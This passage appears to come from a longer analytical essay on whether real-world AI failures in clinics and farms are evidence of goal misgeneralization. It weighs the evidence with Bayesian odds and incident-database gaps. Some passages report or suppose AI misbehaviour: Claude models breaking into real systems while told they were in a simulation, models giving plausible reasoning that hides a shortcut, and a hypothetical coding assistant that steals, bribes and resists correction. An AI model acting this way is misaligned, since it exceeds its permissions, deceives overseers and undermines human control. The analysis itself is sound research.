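| AI Consult in Nairobi | Mostly | Unknown | No sign | Usually | Partly a system failure; benefit unproven |

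Five of the twelve cases are capability failures, which fit the first premise. In four others, the main problem was a threshold, a prompt, the clinic's rules or how staff used advice that was mostly good. Only the Bengali farm model is a candidate for goal misgeneralization, and the evidence for it is incomplete.

Other systems kept working when people used them in new places. Google's retina software recognized severe disease well in both Thailand and India, and an American heart algorithm performed strongly in Nigeria. Their training data also fit more than one rule, as any finite set of examples does. That ambiguity is therefore not enough to cause a failure, and the first premise holds only in the weaker form that some models fail in new places.

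### The same cause in classifiers and agents

Shah and colleagues trace goal misgeneralization to underspecification, which means that two rules can score equally well in training but behave differently on new cases. This applies to both the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin and a leaf classifier.

Barzdukas and colleagues, who trained the "Alice" and "Bob" model, worked out how reinforcement learning might lead a model to adopt one of two such rules over the other. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy *i* has weight wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σ exp(ηⱼ) and earns an average reward rᵢ. Training changes each ηᵢ at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the mixture's average reward. The weights of policies that earn less than the maximum eventually shrink toward zero. If two policies both earn the maximum, the larger weight grows faster.

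Suppose an unintended policy starts with a weight of 30%, the intended one with 20%, and a useless one with 50%. The first two always earn a reward of 1 and the useless one earns 0. By the time the useless policy's weight has fallen to 1%, the unintended policy's has risen to about 82% and the intended one's has fallen to about 17%. Training amplified the unintended policy's head start even though it earned the same reward as the intended one. Real models are not mixtures of fixed policies, so this shows only that the mechanism is possible.

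The main objection to the second premise is that classifiers have no goals. Shah and colleagues do count some shortcuts as misgeneralized goals, such as an X-ray classifier's greater tendency to report pneumonia in images from hospitals with sicker patients. Barzdukas and colleagues instead class shortcut learning as a capability failure. Either way, the field cases are evidence that training can select the wrong rule, but not that the wrong rule would be a goal in a system that plans.

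An experiment with language models comes closer to connecting field failures with more capable AI. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, a 2026 paper, describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always option A. Every label was correct, but the model learned to choose the position, much as a leaf classifier might learn the colour of the background sheet. Its behaviour also changed on kinds of data it was not trained on.

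The paper cites earlier work in which researchers rearranged the examples in a prompt so that the answer was always A. Models then wrote reasoning that justified A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. Unlike a leaf classifier that relies on the background and gives no reasons, a language model that relies on a shortcut may give plausible ones, which makes the shortcut harder for a person to spot.

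It is also unclear how many of the field failures were caused by underspecification, because some X-rays may lack the necessary information and the leaf models were not trained on some of the diseases in the field tests. The best evidence that underspecification matters comes from the retina and potato-leaf models, whose retrained copies gave different results on new images. Those were laboratory comparisons, and nobody has published the same check for most of the deployed products.

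### Whether better models close the gap

The failures may also be temporary, caused by small models and narrow data. Shah and colleagues themselves note that larger models and more training data often improve robustness. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) offers a theoretical reason, using a simplified version of the network behind language models. In its analysis, the largest change of task a model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, so quadrupling the capacity doubles the tolerable change. Tests on 21 existing models showed a broadly similar trend, with diminishing returns in very deep networks.

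*Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) found large but uneven gains from model size in a stress test that pushes a language model off its usual path while it solves a problem. Among Qwen models not yet trained to follow instructions, the smallest still solved 6% of the school mathematics problems it could normally solve under the mildest version of the test, compared with 59% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 39% for the 72-billion-parameter model. After further training to behave as users want, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 93% of such problems. But on a multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell towards the level of guessing at every size, probably because of the exam's format.

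The results for images are less encouraging. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) measured how often vision-language models changed their answers when text was laid over a picture. The smallest model did so in 25% of cases and the larger ones in 38% to 49%, although larger models were generally more accurate on the original pictures.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) includes a test much like the one with leaves and sheets, in which the background is a shortcut for identifying the type of bird. Making ordinary classifiers larger did not help on this test or on microscope images of tissue from different hospitals. Generative classifiers, which learn what images of each class look like as a whole rather than only what separates the classes, were more robust. The researchers concluded that size did not explain this robustness.

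Whether the gap between a model's error on familiar and new conditions has narrowed can depend on how it is measured. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) reports that larger or pretrained models of physical systems often reduced error more on familiar conditions than on new ones. In an invented example, a model's error falls from 10 to 2 on familiar cases and from 20 to 8 on new ones. The difference between the two errors shrinks from 10 to 6, but the error on new cases rises from twice the error on familiar ones to four times. A clinic should care mainly that the error on new cases has fallen to 8, but a developer who tests only familiar cases will underestimate that error by a larger factor than before.

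More varied training data helped with both crop disease and CoinRun, but developers have to know which features to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a major world war and the easy availability of clean water in rich countries. Developers cannot vary them all, so some underspecification will probably remain in much more capable systems.

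Most of these studies also measure whether a system keeps its skill when conditions change. In goal misgeneralization, the system keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal. Better robustness will therefore reduce capability failures but not necessarily goal failures. It could even reveal more goal failures, because an agent that couldn't get past the obstacles in CoinRun would never have shown that it was ignoring the coin. Whether the gap in crop diagnosis shrinks or persists is thus only weak evidence about whether advanced AI will have the right goals.

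Greater capability may also make generalization harder to control. Barzdukas and colleagues expect that more capable models will more easily tell training tasks from real use, and could then behave differently in each. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds too little evidence to determine whether and how the tendencies of today's systems would lead to a loss of human control over future ones.

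### How much a failure should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change confidence in a hypothesis. The odds after the observation equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates.

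Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that advanced AI tends to misgeneralize goals. They expect a system like the leaf classifier to fail in a new place with a probability of 95% if that hypothesis is true and 90% if it is false. The two figures are close because a small model with narrow training data can fail for many reasons that have nothing to do with goals. After seeing a failure, the person's new probability is

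(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 0.31.

The failure raises the belief from 30% to about 31%. A test result four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false would raise it to about 63%.

With these numbers, 26 independent failures would have about the same effect as the single strong test. The field failures are not independent, because many of the leaf results come from one collection of photographs and most of the tuberculosis results come from a few products. After the first few failures with the same cause, another one should barely change anyone's mind.

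On the same assumptions, a system that worked in its new setting would lower the belief from 30% to about 18%. If the person had instead expected a 50% chance of failure if the belief were true and 47.5% if it were false, a failure would still raise the belief to about 31%, but a success would lower it only to 29%. Because the effect of a success depends heavily on how common the person expected failures to be, a sound argument has to count successes as well as failures.

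A test with a likelihood ratio of four would need a system that is clearly capable in the new setting, correct training feedback, and a result that is hard to explain without an unintended goal. Low-resource settings could be good places for such tests, because conditions that stay fixed in most training data vary there. For example, developers might train an adviser on records from districts where the referral hospital is always within reach, then tell it that a flood has closed the road. If, across many cases, the adviser correctly explains that the patient cannot reach the hospital but still recommends it over a nearby clinic that could treat them, ignorance would be a poor explanation.

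*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems, although their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Unlike most of the systems in the field cases, these models clearly remained competent. When researchers replayed parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model usually carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe.

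### What the public record leaves out

Unlike most records of field failures, a scan of that kind has a denominator, the number of cases in which a failure could have occurred. Suppose that 20 of 200 deployments fail, and that researchers and journalists publish half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes. Readers would find ten failures and nine successes, and might conclude that about half of such systems fail when the true share is 10%. Vendors have an incentive to publish successes instead, so the bias can go either way.

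The mere existence of published failures is very weak evidence about whether advanced AI misgeneralizes goals, because some failures would occur either way. If organizations deploy 1,000 systems and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that none fails is about 0.004%. The failure rate could be more informative, but calculating it requires knowing how many systems were in use or how many answers they gave.

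Incident databases, which collect public reports of harm from AI, cannot supply that number, and they also have large geographical gaps. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that African incidents averaged about 1.3% of the entries in the OECD's monitor and 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's population. Lower use of AI may explain part of the difference, since Bengio and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of people use AI in many lower-income economies. Without a count of the systems in use, nobody can tell how much of it comes from missing reports.

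Most of the African entries in the databases concern deepfakes, scams and fraud, which are easy to discover because they happen in public. Iradukunda argues that the databases are likely to miss harms that are spread thinly or occur inside less visible institutions. For example, journalists are unlikely to learn of a missed case of tuberculosis.

The number of entries also depends on how hard people look. The AI Incident Database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, after an editor searched news from the Balkans and southeastern Europe for cases the database had missed. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) measures media attention to different harms, which can rise or fall without any change in the harms. Coverage of AI incidents seems to be growing, but OECD figures show that it has fallen as a share of all AI news. That share doesn't account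 for how much people use AI.

Individual entries can also be wrong. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026) overstates the loss in the Chuzhou case sixfold because it gives 150 mu as 150 acres. The entry listed on the AI Incident Database's *Farmers* page has the correct figure of about 25 acres.

凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives a fuller account. Its reporter read the farmer's conversation with the app. The title of the chatbot's plan mentioned both sesame and aerial spraying, so neither the crop nor the spraying method was missing information. The company's customer service said the app has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the internet. If so, a web page about soybeans could explain the mistake at least as well as an unintended goal could. An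 investigator needs such details to apply the four-question test, but a database entry would not make them clear.

### Starting from present harms

Some critics want safety research to begin with real accidents and build its theories from them, rather than ask what failures in clinics suggest about future AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares each of three technical safety problems from an influential 2016 list with real cases.

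An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and its human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a system for checking operators' behavior but rarely used it. American accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Either a better pedestrian detector or regular use of the existing checks on operators might have saved the woman.

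The medical example comes from a rich hospital. A cancer centre in Texas spent $62 million over five years on an adviser based on IBM's Watson. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so Watson was trained on guidelines and journal articles instead. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but the four cases did not change Watson's recommendations. The programme ended before any physician trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

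Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should test their ideas of safety against real cases, and that accidents rarely come from a technical malfunction alone. The table of field cases partly supports these conclusions. An engineer who thought only about the rules a model had learned might have retrained the retina model in Thailand, although changing the referral rules and the image check would have helped more.

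In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) look at an earlier stage, data collection. They interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who worked on problems such as cancer detection and crop disease. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which problems with data compound and cause harm later. For example, developers trained models for eye disease on clean images, and the models failed on images with small specks of dust. In India, patrollers disputed a model's predictions of where poachers would strike, and it turned out that most past attacks were missing from the data.

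The practitioners blamed incentives for much of this. Papers about models bring jobs and prestige, while careful data collection is slow and earns little credit. Some cascades took two or three years to appear, and by then the people who collected the data might have moved on. The 92% figure reflects what interviewees remembered, and the researchers found many of them through professional networks, so it is not an estimate of how many projects fail.

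The problems also differed by region, although the groups were small. Conflicting incentives between developers and the partners who collected data affected 8 of the 14 practitioners in Africa and 2 of the 16 in the United States. Physical problems, such as dirt on a lens or a camera moving in the wind, affected 6 of the 14 in Africa and 10 of the 16 in the United States. Evidently, models also break outside the laboratory in rich countries.

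Newer systems still have these problems. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) extends the same concerns to language models and agents, whose data may include other models' text and judgments, as well as whatever an agent collects while it works.

Others reply to these critics that future systems pose a problem that past accidents cannot reveal. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that learns to get people to click the button that accepts its work. At first, writing good code is the best way to do this, so the assistant behaves exactly as the company wants. When it becomes capable enough, it finds that stealing money and bribing people works better. Shah and colleagues consider the details of the story implausible, but know of no technical reason that rules out a catastrophe of this kind.

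Learning from accidents works when failures appear early and people can correct them. In Thailand, nurses saw the rejected photographs immediately, and the team changed the rules. The imagined assistant would produce no failures for its developers to study until it could resist correction. This is a good reason not to rely on past cases alone, but it does not show that such a system is likely. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so the examples are little evidence of how often it occurs. They call for experiments that vary features held fixed in training and count how many of the changes cause goal misgeneralization.

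Field cases are much better evidence about whether people will catch an AI system's mistakes. Clinicians in Nairobi often followed the older tool's harmful advice. The farmer in Chuzhou had never noticed the warning at the top of his screen, and the Turkish pupils did not realize that a chatbot had harmed their learning. More capable AI will not give a clinician more time per patient or make a small warning easier to notice.

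Organizations will also decide how much damage a failure can do. Bengio and colleagues write that the risk of losing control depends partly on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. Managers like those at Uber will make many of these choices. Field studies can measure how well people and organizations supervise AI today, but they may overestimate how well the same supervision would work on systems whose mistakes are harder to recognize.
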